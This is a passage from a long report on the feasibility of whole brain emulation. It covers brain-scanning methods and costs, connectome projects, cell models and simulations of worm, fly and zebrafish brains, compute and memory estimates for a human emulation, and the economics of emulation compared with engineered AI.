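Developers can also substitute within a single approach, making up for an inefficient algorithm with more compute, or for scarce compute with a better algorithm. Roughly, an AI system reaches a given ability when the efficiency of its algorithm multiplied by its compute is large enough, so progress on either brings the date closer. Emulation has a separate threshold for each requirement, so a scan ten times sharper would not show how a synapse changes overnight.

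Compute could eventually replace some of the laboratory work on cell models if researchers simulated synapses molecule by molecule to find the rules they follow. The LessWrong post puts the cost of this at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of an equivalent experiment with current algorithms, so it is a poor substitute today, but it would improve as computing became cheaper. The scan is harder to replace, because any substitute would have to get a person's knowledge and skills from somewhere other than their brain. The obvious source is what people have written and recorded, but a machine trained on that would be engineered AI.

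## Scanning a human brain: methods, speed and cost

Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that extensions of existing technology could probably achieve emulation. Their claim is easiest to check for scanning, because researchers can already scan small brains and calculate how many machines they would need to scan a human one.

### How researchers map a brain

Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometers wide, and the thinnest axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, are about 50 nanometers across. To follow them, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometers on a side. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points much closer than 250 nanometers, so for decades only electron microscopes would do. With them, the work goes as follows:

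1. Technicians pump preservative chemicals through the blood vessels as the animal dies, which fixes the cells' structure in place, and then remove the brain.
2. They stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which stick to membranes and make the outlines of cells visible.
3. They cut it into slices 30 to 100 nanometers thick and image each one. Alternatively, they image the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer and image the new surface.
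4. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from one to the next.
5. People proofread the result. They look for split errors, where the software has broken one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, where it has joined two neurons together.

An axon one millimeter long runs through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometers apart. One tracing mistake can attach everything beyond that point to the wrong cell.

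Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, enlarges tissue so that light microscopes can show the same detail. Researchers embed fixed tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in diapers and add water. The gel swells and stretches the tissue with it. One method suited to mapping stretches tissue by up to 24 times in each direction, so two points 20 nanometers apart end up nearly 500 nanometers apart. A 2025 method, LICONN, swelled small pieces of mouse brain 16-fold and used a standard light microscope. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, tracing with LICONN was about as accurate as the best work with electron microscopes.

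Electron microscopes still give sharper images, but the images are gray and show very little chemistry, only shape. Different receptor proteins look alike in them, and researchers can tag only one or two kinds per slice. In expanded tissue, researchers can attach fluorescent antibodies to four to six kinds of protein at a time, and to about twenty by staining repeatedly. The LICONN team marked excitatory and inhibitory synapses this way, as well as gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells that are hard to find with an electron microscope. Cell models need this information, though wiring and labels together may not be enough to make a brain run.

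Both methods destroy the brain, so anyone copied this way would have to be dead already or die in the process. Fixing kills the cells, and nobody can reassemble tissue after slicing or swelling it. Scanners that work on living brains are far too coarse. Functional MRI can at best distinguish points about 100,000 nanometers apart. The best light microscopes for living tissue reach about 1,000 nanometers, but only in the outermost millimeter. X-rays pass through thick tissue, but the dose needed for fine detail damages it.

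### Maps finished so far

The first connectome, published in 1986, covered the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers traced it by hand over 16 years, at an estimated cost of $16,500 per neuron. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons 2026) counts nine more worms and two fruit flies with complete wiring diagrams since then.

The first adult fly brain to be fully mapped has about 140,000 neurons. Software did most of the tracing, but UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that 287 researchers and a group of volunteers spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting it. In September 2026 another team published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, a specimen the size of a poppy seed with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images, according to UKRI's *World-first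 map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

No one has mapped the whole brain of any mammal. The largest mouse sample, about a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, contains more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, according to *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* (Neuroscience News). Proofreaders had fully checked only about 1,700 of its neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Jain (2024), in *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, announced a similar reconstruction of a small piece of human cortex, in which people had proofread about 100 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

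### The arithmetic for a human brain

The amount of imaging can be measured in microscope-years, where one microscope-year is one machine running day and night for a year. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimeters, or $5 \times 10^{17}$ voxels at 10 nanometers. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones and image up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. After allowing for downtime and sample changes, Zanichelli and colleagues put the real rate at 100 to 200 million. At the higher rate, a mouse brain takes

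$$\frac{5 \times 10^{17}}{2 \times 10^{8}\ \text{per second}} = 2.5 \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} \approx 80\ \text{years}$$

on one machine, or four years on twenty. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it needs $80 \times 2{,}400 \approx 190{,}000$ microscope-years, and twice that at the lower rate.

An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about the same again. If each machine lasted five years, scanning one human brain would use up 38,000 of them and cost between $38 billion and $760 billion. A 2026 estimate puts the cost at roughly $100 billion.

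Expansion looks worse when done with an ordinary microscope. LICONN used one that was not chosen for speed, and took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimeter. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimeters a year and take 900,000 years to image a human brain. The same 2026 estimate replaces it with a light-sheet microscope, which illuminates a whole plane of tissue at once and can collect voxels 56 times faster, reducing the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. At up to $250,000 per microscope, buying enough to finish in one year would cost about $4 billion.

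The figure of 16,000 assumes a microscope with the speed of the Allen Institute's ExA-SPIM and the sharpness of LICONN. Nobody has built such a microscope. ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope, gets its speed by using large voxels. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) calculate in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* that even after 24-fold expansion these voxels would measure about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometers, probably too coarse to trace every neuron.

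Collins and colleagues made their own calculations for microscopes that might be sharp enough. The fastest of these microscopes images the top layer of expanded tissue, dissolves it with ultraviolet light, and then images the next one.

| Method | Microscope-years, mouse | Microscope-years, human | Price of one microscope | Shown to work at this resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 80 | 190,000 | $0.5–10 million | Yes |
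| Expansion, standard light microscope (LICONN) | 370 | 900,000 | A few hundred thousand dollars | Yes, on tiny samples |
| Expansion, fast light sheet (2026 estimate) | 7 | 16,000 | $175,000–250,000 | No |
| Expansion, dissolving layers (Collins and colleagues) | 5 | 11,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Expansion, two other light sheets (Collins and colleagues) | 155–227 | 373,000–545,000 | $104,000–120,000 | No |

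For a one-year scan, two of the unproven methods would need $3 billion to $4 billion worth of microscopes, and the other two would need $39 billion to $65 billion worth. Expansion could therefore be far cheaper than electron microscopy or save very little, depending on which microscope can be made to work.

Preparing the tissue would add to the cost of the microscopes. Someone would have to divide the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimeter, and each block would take four or five days to prepare, including about an hour and a half of hands-on work. Completing the scan in one year would require a staff of 1,000 to 2,000, or an equivalent number of robots.

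Storing the images is a smaller problem than it sounds. Collins and colleagues estimate the raw data at about 206 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes), which would cost $2.3 billion to store at 2023 prices. Researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without making the neurons much harder to trace, and the same compression would cut the cost to about $18 million.

### What automated tracing has done to the cost

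Until recently, proofreading was much more expensive than imaging. According to Schons, the research foundation Wellcome estimated in 2023 that producing a whole mouse connectome with electron microscopes would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and would take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the manual work at about 100,000 person-years.

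Dividing the dollars by the person-years gives $70,000 to $210,000 per worker per year. Zanichelli and colleagues mention outsourced proofreaders at $10 an hour, which would bring the total down to about $2 billion. Either way, people would cost much more than microscopes, because tracing neurons takes so many manual corrections. In the mouse cortex sample, tracing some 1,500 neurons took more than a million corrections, or about 700 per neuron, according to E11 Bio (2025), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods.

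Machine learning has since cut this work sharply. On the male fly, *Autoproof* (2025) reports a model that lets proofreaders find 90 percent of the needed merges with 20 percent of the effort. For mouse neurons, which are larger and more tangled, the main advance is PATHFINDER, a 2025 system from Google Research. It proposes ways to join fragments and rejects those that would produce an implausible neuron. Tests on a sample of mouse cortex suggested it could make proofreading up to 84 times faster, which would reduce Wellcome's 100,000 person-years to about 1,200.

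A later result from the same group suggests a smaller gain. In April 2026, Januszewski and Rieger reported in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes reduced its errors by 4.4 percent, which they calculate would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, the total before this improvement was $157 / 0.044$, or nearly 3,600 person-years. At Wellcome's implied wages, the two totals give a proofreading cost of roughly $80 million to $750 million, which is comparable to the cost of imaging and a small fraction of the 2023 estimate.

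A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. At the same effort per neuron, proofreading a map of it would take 1.5 million to 4.4 million person-years and cost at least $100 billion. Schons calculates that to map a human brain for a billion dollars, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent, compared with about $100 in recent projects on small animals. Software would therefore have to do nearly all the checking for a human scan.

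E11 Bio wants to make tracing easier by labeling the neurons. It uses viruses to deliver genes that make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which serves as a barcode. Researchers could then match two pieces of a neuron even if the tissue between them was missing. With 25 proteins, each present or absent, there are about 34 million barcodes, so some 2,400 human neurons would share each one. That matters mainly when neurons with the same barcode also connect to each other, which Zanichelli and colleagues expect to happen for about 10 million of the brain's roughly 80 billion neurons.

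Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that E11 Bio expects to deliver a mouse connectome in five years for $100 million once its tools are complete. But its method uses viruses that have to reach neurons while the neurons are alive, and the best virus given through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. To scan a human brain this way, doctors would first have to infect nearly every neuron in a living person's brain.

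Schons now expects a first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars and a first human one about $100 billion, with later human scans costing tens of billions. Schons gets the human figures simply by multiplying the mouse figures by 1,000, at current equipment prices, and assumes that software has more or less taken over proofreading. If that happens, engineered AI will have removed one of the largest obstacles to emulation, so anyone who expects cheap brain scans soon must also expect further progress in AI.

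### Whether money and machines are enough

Emulation's proponents were right that scanning a brain would not require understanding how it thinks. Costs have fallen steeply without that understanding, and none of the remaining steps requires it. A sufficiently rich government could now start building a factory to scan a human brain with electron microscopes, but it would spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on a process that no one has tested on a whole mouse brain.

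The process could fail where images of separate pieces of tissue must be joined. E11 Bio points out that no one has traced neurons through even a millimeter of sliced tissue in all three dimensions, because lost or damaged slices break the map into separate chunks. E11 Bio has an interest in making this point, since it offers barcodes as a solution. The male fly team cut a specimen the size of a poppy seed into 66 pieces and joined the images, but a human brain would have more than a million blocks, and many human axons would cross dozens of them.

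Joining the pieces is a bigger problem for the cheaper method. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 meters long, so technicians would have to cut it up before or after swelling it. Collins and colleagues found no proven way to do either. The materials that hold tissue firm for slicing may stop it from swelling, while the swollen gel is soft and hard to cut cleanly. They think an expansion-based human connectome might be feasible in about 25 to 50 years if the technology keeps advancing, but call this highly uncertain. They recommend exploring X-ray methods before anyone makes an enormous investment. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) reports the first X-ray images of cells in expanded tissue. The images show only the cell bodies, not the fibers that connect them.

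The $4 billion scan is therefore not yet possible, even with the money in hand. Funding could pay for the development work, which looks like ordinary engineering, and trying to scan a mouse brain would be a cheap way to find out what goes wrong, even if the attempt failed.

The more serious risk is still that a scan misses a molecule the cell models need. Schons suggests that modelers may need hundreds of molecular labels, far more than the twenty or so that researchers can now apply. At five labels per pass, 200 labels would mean imaging the brain 40 times, which would raise the cost of the microscopes from $4 billion to $160 billion or make the scan take 40 years. Software could supply some of the labels, since the LICONN team trained a model to locate certain synapse proteins from the shape of the tissue alone. But a model can only learn to predict proteins that researchers thought to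 label in the training samples.

Some scanning methods keep every slice on a wafer or tape, so researchers who find that a label is missing can stain and image the slices again. The male fly team shaved away each layer after imaging it, so nothing is left to stain. Even stored slices would not help if the preservative had washed out or altered the molecule the label would mark.

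## Cell models and compute: what is known and what is missing

To simulate a scanned brain, a computer needs cell models, which are rules for how each cell changes over time. These rules have to cover changes that take a millisecond and changes that take weeks, and scientists understand the fast changes far better than the slow ones.

### From milliseconds to weeks

A neuron collects signals until the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, and then sends a pulse, or spike, along its axon. This takes milliseconds. The simplest model in wide use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, needs one equation:

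$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{rest}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the voltage and $I$ the incoming current. The constants $V_{rest}$, $R$ and $\tau$ set where the voltage settles, how strongly it responds to the current and how fast it leaks away. When $V$ reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets $V$. More detailed models split the neuron into compartments and track the channels that let charged particles through the membrane, using equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Physiologists have checked these equations against real cells for decades but have not settled how much detail an emulation needs. A neuron model with compartments can take about 100 times as much computing as the single equation.

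Synapses also change for a few tenths of a second to several seconds after a spike. In the standard model, by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram, $x$ is the share of a synapse's chemical messenger that is ready for release, and $u$ is the fraction of it that a spike releases. The signal is proportional to $ux$. If $u$ is one half, a spike arriving at a full synapse releases half its supply, leaving half for a spike straight afterwards. The supply then recovers. The model fits laboratory recordings well, but its constants differ between kinds of synapse, and a wiring diagram does not show them.

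Learning depends on slower changes. Over minutes to hours, synapses become stronger or weaker in ways that can last. In one family of rules, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. These rules reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate cells in fixed patterns, but nobody knows whether they hold for the irregular activity of a living brain. They also leave out sleep, stress, hormones and genes, all of which affect memory. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones, a process modelers know least about.

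The slow rules are hard to learn partly because nobody can measure all the molecules in the same synapse twice. To find out what an hour of activity does to a synapse, researchers would want to see its molecules before and after. The microscopes that show this much detail need dead tissue, sliced or swollen, so they can't show the same synapse at a later time. Microscopes for living brains can show the small bumps on which many synapses sit growing or shrinking over weeks, at least near the surface. With fluorescent tags they can also show a few kinds of receptor coming and going, but not all the other molecules that may matter. Researchers can instead grow neurons in a dish, treat many of them alike, and preserve some at the start, some after ten minutes and some after an hour. They then have to assume that all the cells started out the same and that cells in a dish behave like cells in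 a brain.

Each of these measurements might cost $30 to $100, after the neurons have spent one to three months maturing. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the cheapest projected scan of a human brain. It is unclear how many an emulation would need. If there were 500 types of cell, a million measurements would allow 2,000 per type, which is just enough to test every combination of ten input patterns, ten starting states, ten chemical environments and two durations. Simulating the molecules would avoid the need to grow neurons in a dish, but a recent simulation of about 1,000 molecules in one synaptic bump took roughly 2,400 processor-core hours to simulate ten seconds.

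Errors in the slow rules that govern learning would probably matter more than errors in the fast rules that govern firing. Hanson argues that ems equivalent to workers on mild drugs would be good enough. This argument fits firing quite well, since people who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but it fits learning less well. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative, impair the formation of new memories, and a change to a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might start out much like the original person and then drift, as someone might after years on a drug. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most em work, and the drift may not matter for them, but it could matter for the em they are copied from, which has to be trained first.

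### What four decades with the worm's wiring have produced

Critics of emulation often bring up the worm *C. elegans*. As Schons paraphrases them in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm, so how could they manage anything bigger? The diagram lists about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions among 302 neurons. An ordinary computer can run a model that size, but nobody has built one that other researchers accept as an emulation.

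OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011, tried to simulate the worm from its ion channels up to its moving body. Its modelers had electrical recordings for only a few of the channels and borrowed values for the rest from related channels in other animals. The simulated worm could crawl, but signals passed only from its neurons to its body and not back.

BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, added the missing feedback. It has detailed models of 136 neurons, fewer than half of the worm's total, with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and grouped the others with those five by function. The team then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. Connected to a body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid, the model zigzags toward food much as a worm does. But its synapses never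 change, while a real worm learns which smells go with food. The match with recorded activity is also weaker evidence for the model because the team tuned the synapses to produce it.

The wiring diagram also has limits. White and colleagues pieced it together from several animals, and later work found that 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a more direct test from 2023, in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not travel as expected from the diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that spread outside the synapses. The worm's genome codes for more than 300 neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, and no worm simulation includes them.

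Copying the worm from its wiring alone has failed, and the experiment with light gives a good reason why. A human brain would not necessarily be hundreds of millions of times harder, because the number of rules to find depends on how many kinds of neuron there are. Biologists sort the worm's 302 neurons into 118 classes, so a brain with several hundred types would have at most about ten times as many. The worm is also an unusual animal, since most of its neurons send graded signals instead of spikes and it relies heavily on chemicals outside the synapses.

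The worm is also hard to record from. Schons notes that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its diameter every second and that its body bends into shapes no tracking software can follow. The best recordings cover about half the worm's neurons, for minutes at a time. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and these could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

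These are fair excuses, and funding was small, but they also undercut the argument that emulation needs only measurement. Researchers had the wiring of a 302-neuron animal before the tools existed to measure it properly, and they still do not have all of those tools.

### The fly, and how to tell a copy from a puppet

The fly gives better evidence for copying a brain from its wiring. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a network of more than 125,000 integrate-and-fire neurons built from the map of an adult fly's central brain. As *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains, every neuron had the same threshold, delay and other constants. The strength of each connection was its number of synapses in the map, made positive or negative according to the neurotransmitter and multiplied by a single constant for the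 whole brain, which Shiu's team found by trial and error.

They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched which others fired. Although built from little more than a wiring diagram and one adjustable number, the model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that flies need to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, and the team confirmed this in live flies by activating such neurons with light. The model did similarly well for the circuit flies use to clean their antennae.

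The fly simulation also tested only short reflexes. Most of the virtual neurons were silent during simulated feeding, and the model included neither hunger nor learning. Mineault adds that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring largely determines behavior, whereas much in the mammalian cortex depends on learning. Success with the fly is therefore limited evidence about human brains.

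In March 2026 Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body, and its chief executive appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Specialists objected at once. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment.

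Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the walking and grooming that impressed viewers are routines in the body model, which the brain model only switches on. A fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body, and Eon Systems used a handful. Because the body model produces so much of the movement, even random signals could result in what looks like a fly's behavior. The glowing neural activity in the video came from a separate model of the visual system, which Eon itself described as "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

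Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered Eon's announcement with an experiment, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. They fed readings from 148 sensors in the body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. They then trained a separate neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. The combination walked very realistically, although a worm has no legs and has fewer neurons in total than the motor neurons a fly uses for its legs. Brunton and colleagues point out that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because all the learning happened in the trained network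 between brain and body.

This shows that lifelike movement is very weak evidence that a model copies a brain. It does not undermine the earlier results of Shiu and colleagues, because those rested on predictions about particular neurons that experimenters then checked in living flies. Nobody could derive such predictions from the sphinx. Eon's fly falls between the two, because its brain model has yielded successful predictions but the video did not test any of them.

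A better test would examine the activity inside the model. Flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. Carboncopies and the online essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* both raise the question of whether the uploaded fly had this signal. The September 2026 map of a male fly includes the nerve cord, which carries commands to the legs and wings, so modelers can now replace some of the hand-made connections between brain and body. The map's release also prompted many online demonstrations in which fly brains played video games and traded cryptocurrency. Mineault looked at those whose code was public and found that most made little real use of the wiring. The maker of the fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had trained it on a single track, and it could not play others.

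### Fish, mice and people

Zebrafish larvae may give modelers the combination of data that the worm and the fly lack. They are transparent, and microscopes can record the activity of about 80 percent of their roughly 100,000 neurons. Most existing models cover a single ability. For example, simZFish connects a simple neural network to a virtual eye and body to reproduce how the larva responds to moving surroundings. It has also controlled a swimming robot.

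Recording neural activity and mapping the wiring in the same fish took researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google years, hundreds of attempts and over $10 million. They recorded about 70,000 neurons while the fish performed tasks, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. In September 2026 they released a preliminary version of the combined data, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Researchers can now build a model from the wiring and check it neuron by neuron against the activity recorded in that same brain.

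Nothing like this exists for the whole brain of a mammal. The MICrONS project recorded activity and mapped wiring in the same cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, but researchers are still proofreading the map. A 2020 model of part of the mouse's visual cortex has about 52,000 neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a mouse brain. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 with the goal of simulating a rodent brain, later modeled 4.2 million rat neurons, about 2 percent of the rat brain's total. Researchers had to infer most of the connections in both models from statistics, since nobody has mapped a larger piece of rodent brain than the MICrONS sample.

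Human-scale models rely even more on guesswork. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate about five minutes of activity in 86 billion neurons. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's head and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a brain. It showed that a computer can hold a network that big, but it showed very little about how brains work.

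### How much computing a brain needs

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report gave a range of estimates for running a human brain in real time. At the low end was $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, for a model that treats groups of neurons as averages. Individual spiking neurons would take $10^{18}$, detailed electrical models $10^{22}$ and the chemistry inside cells $10^{25}$. A model that tracks how clusters of proteins spread through each cell would need $10^{30}$, fifteen orders of magnitude more than the cheapest one. (Following every molecule separately would take $10^{43}$.)

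The range is so wide because the total compute is the number of things the model tracks, multiplied by the work each takes per update and by how often the model updates them. All three increase as the model gets more detailed. A brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, more than $10^{14}$ synapses and something like $10^{21}$ protein molecules, and simulating chemical reactions takes much shorter time steps than simulating spikes. The 2007 workshop guessed that the level of detail needed lies between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, which narrows the range to seven orders of magnitude.

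Zanichelli and colleagues' moderately detailed case gives one estimate within it. It has 86 billion neurons of five compartments each and 170 trillion synapses with the short-term changes described above, and it updates everything 10,000 times a second. A neuron takes about 3.45 million operations a second, and a synapse takes eight per update, or 80,000 a second:

$$8.6\times10^{10} \times 3.45\times10^{6} \approx 3\times10^{17} \qquad 1.7\times10^{14} \times 8\times10^{4} \approx 1.4\times10^{19}$$

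The calculation requires about $1.4\times10^{19}$ FLOP/s, 98 percent of it for synapses. Nvidia's H100, a high-end AI chip, reaches about $6.7\times10^{13}$ FLOP/s on this kind of work, so the calculation needs roughly 209,000 of them. Comparisons with existing AI data centers usually make this requirement look easier to meet, because they count the chips' peak speed at multiplying large matrices, which brain models cannot use.

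Moving the data is a bigger problem. At 16 bytes per synapse, the model takes up 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Reading all of it 10,000 times a second would take about nine million H100s.

Most of that computation is unnecessary, though, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second. A program can wait until a spike reaches a synapse and then calculate in one step, with about 100 operations, how the synapse has changed since its last update. This cuts the arithmetic for synapses 800-fold. The realistic saving for the whole simulation is between 10-fold and 50-fold, because the neurons still need constant updating and the chips have to send spikes to each other.

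After that, the limit is memory. The model has to store every synapse whether or not it is active, and rules for long-term learning roughly double the storage to more than 5 petabytes. Storing some numbers less precisely cuts this to about 3.5 petabytes, enough to fill about 40,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce the number of H100s to 20,000 or even 10,000, though nobody has tested that on a realistic brain model. These figures are the basis for a 2026 estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s per human emulation.

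The estimate looks optimistic compared with actual simulations. The Fudan simulation used simpler neurons and far fewer synapses, yet it ran 120 times slower than real time on 14,000 older chips because the chips spent most of their time waiting for messages from one another. Engineers have measured the saving from updating synapses only when spikes arrive, but they have done so on single chips, not across thousands.

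If the estimate is right, however, the hardware already exists. One forecast based on chip production puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run about 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else. At $2 an hour per chip, a 20,000-chip emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, 800 times a wage of $50. The price would have to halve nearly ten times to match that wage, which would take about nineteen years if it halved every two. The same chips might run the emulation at up to five times human speed, cutting the cost of an hour's work to $8,000. They could not go much faster, because each chip needs about 11 microseconds to update its share of the neurons, and at ten times human speed it would have only 10 microseconds. Running emulations over a very wide range of speeds at proportional cost, as Hanson predicts, would require different hardware.

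All of this assumes that the moderate case includes enough detail. By the 2008 report's estimate for detailed electrical models, emulating one brain would take 150 million H100s, nearly four times the world's supply. By its estimate for modeling cell chemistry, emulating one brain would take 3,700 times the world's supply. Nobody can say how far away we are from having enough compute without knowing which cell models are good enough.

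### Why data is the bottleneck

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data limits brain models more than a lack of computing power does. The worm is evidence for this, since hardware from the 1980s could run a simple model of it.

A model's constants have to come from recordings of living cells, and several sets of constants often fit recordings of ordinary activity equally well. A neuron might be quiet because little excites it, or because another neuron strongly inhibits it. To tell which, an experimenter has to switch the other neuron off. Doing that for all the neurons of a worm would take thousands of hours of experiments. Mammal brains are also physically hard to record from, because light microscopes can image only about a millimeter into a living brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

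The best optical recordings follow a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. Recording capacity has risen about 100-fold since 2008. If it kept rising 100-fold every seventeen years, it would be enough for a whole mouse brain in about 24 years and a human one in about 50. But that would require overcoming the limit on recording depth, and Schons thinks whole-brain recording in mice may come only late this century, if ever.

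A human emulation will therefore almost certainly have to do without complete recordings. Researchers plan to learn from worms, flies and fish how a neuron's shape and molecules predict its behavior, and then to infer the behavior of human neurons from a scan. Schons calls this speculative and surprisingly underexplored. For it to work, the scan would have to capture more, perhaps including hundreds of molecular labels. If the method fails, more scanning or computing won't help, so cell models are the requirement most likely to be met last and the one whose arrival is hardest to predict.

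Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, has nevertheless put dates and costs on all three stages:

| Brain | First convincing emulation | Cost | Allowance for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish | 2029–2034 | About $100 million | None given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

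The mouse and human dates depend on succeeding with a smaller brain first, and Schons calls the budgets and dates optimistic. The human cost is lower than Schons's estimate of about $100 billion for the first human wiring map at current prices, so it presumably depends on imaging becoming much cheaper. Even the low figure is several times the roughly $8 billion that Schons estimates the world spent on basic neuroscience, excluding medical research, over ten years.

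With the allowance for error, the human dates range from the late 2040s to nearly 2100, which includes the median of 2064 from Sandberg's simulation. Hanson's 2008 range began in 2028, which no longer looks possible because nobody has mapped the wiring of even a mouse brain. If compute keeps getting cheaper, waiting for the cell models would at least make the first em less expensive. If the price halves every two years, the $40,000 hour would cost about as much as an hour of human work by the mid-2040s, shortly before Schons's earliest human date.

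Schons doubts that AI will shorten these timelines as much as AI enthusiasts expect. Faster computers don't speed up chemistry, and the work involves growing cells, preparing tissue and running long series of experiments in which each depends on the last.

Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because modelers will have to combine data from many brains to get enough. Hanson expected emulation to arrive first mainly because he thought a scan would copy everything a skilled adult had learned, which a generic emulation would not do.

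## Machine learning pays at every step, emulation mostly at the end

By Schons's estimates, someone would have to spend about $1.1 billion on fly and mouse emulations before starting on a human one. A fly or a mouse cannot do anyone's job, so whoever pays for those two gets no labor in return, and the human may still be decades away. According to the commercial argument, private money will therefore go mostly to engineered AI, which will arrive first as a result:

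1. A slightly better AI system is a product, so revenue from each step helps to pay for the next.
2. Nearly all of a human emulation's value as a worker appears only when it works and costs less than a human wage.
3. Investors discount prizes that are distant, uncertain and arrive all at once.
4. So engineered AI will attract far more money than emulation.
5. The extra money will speed up engineered AI enough to decide the order.

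The fifth premise is easy to overlook, but without it the argument predicts only which field will be richer.

Imperfect AI systems have found buyers for decades. People used early machine translation to get the gist of foreign web pages, even though it was often wrong. Emulation has no equally useful halfway stage. An em would be worthless as an employee if it went mad after ten minutes or cost too much. Scanning a human brain also requires the person's death, and at the 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour, the resulting em would be cheaper than only a handful of the world's best-paid chief executives.

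### Hanson's investors

Hanson expected emulation to come first, but he described its payoff in much the same way. In "Emulations Go Foom", a post of 22 November 2008 in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, he wrote that a bot (his word then for an em) would be "of little direct value" if it cost more than any human wage, adjusted for its speed. He wrote that exclusive rights to a bot that cost less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars.

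Hanson then considered when investors would act on this. An attempt with a 1 percent chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but investors would keep only a small part of that value. He also doubted that any group able to direct a trillion dollars would believe the project was feasible, because too many clever-looking people make crazy claims. He thought dozens of groups would try once a 1 percent attempt cost less than a billion dollars. Because few investors tolerate a decade of losses, he expected most of these projects to fail within ten years and serve as warnings to the others.

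If fifty groups each had an independent 1 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 40 percent of the time, at a total cost of up to $50 billion. The chances would not be independent, though, because all fifty groups would fail if nobody had good enough cell models.

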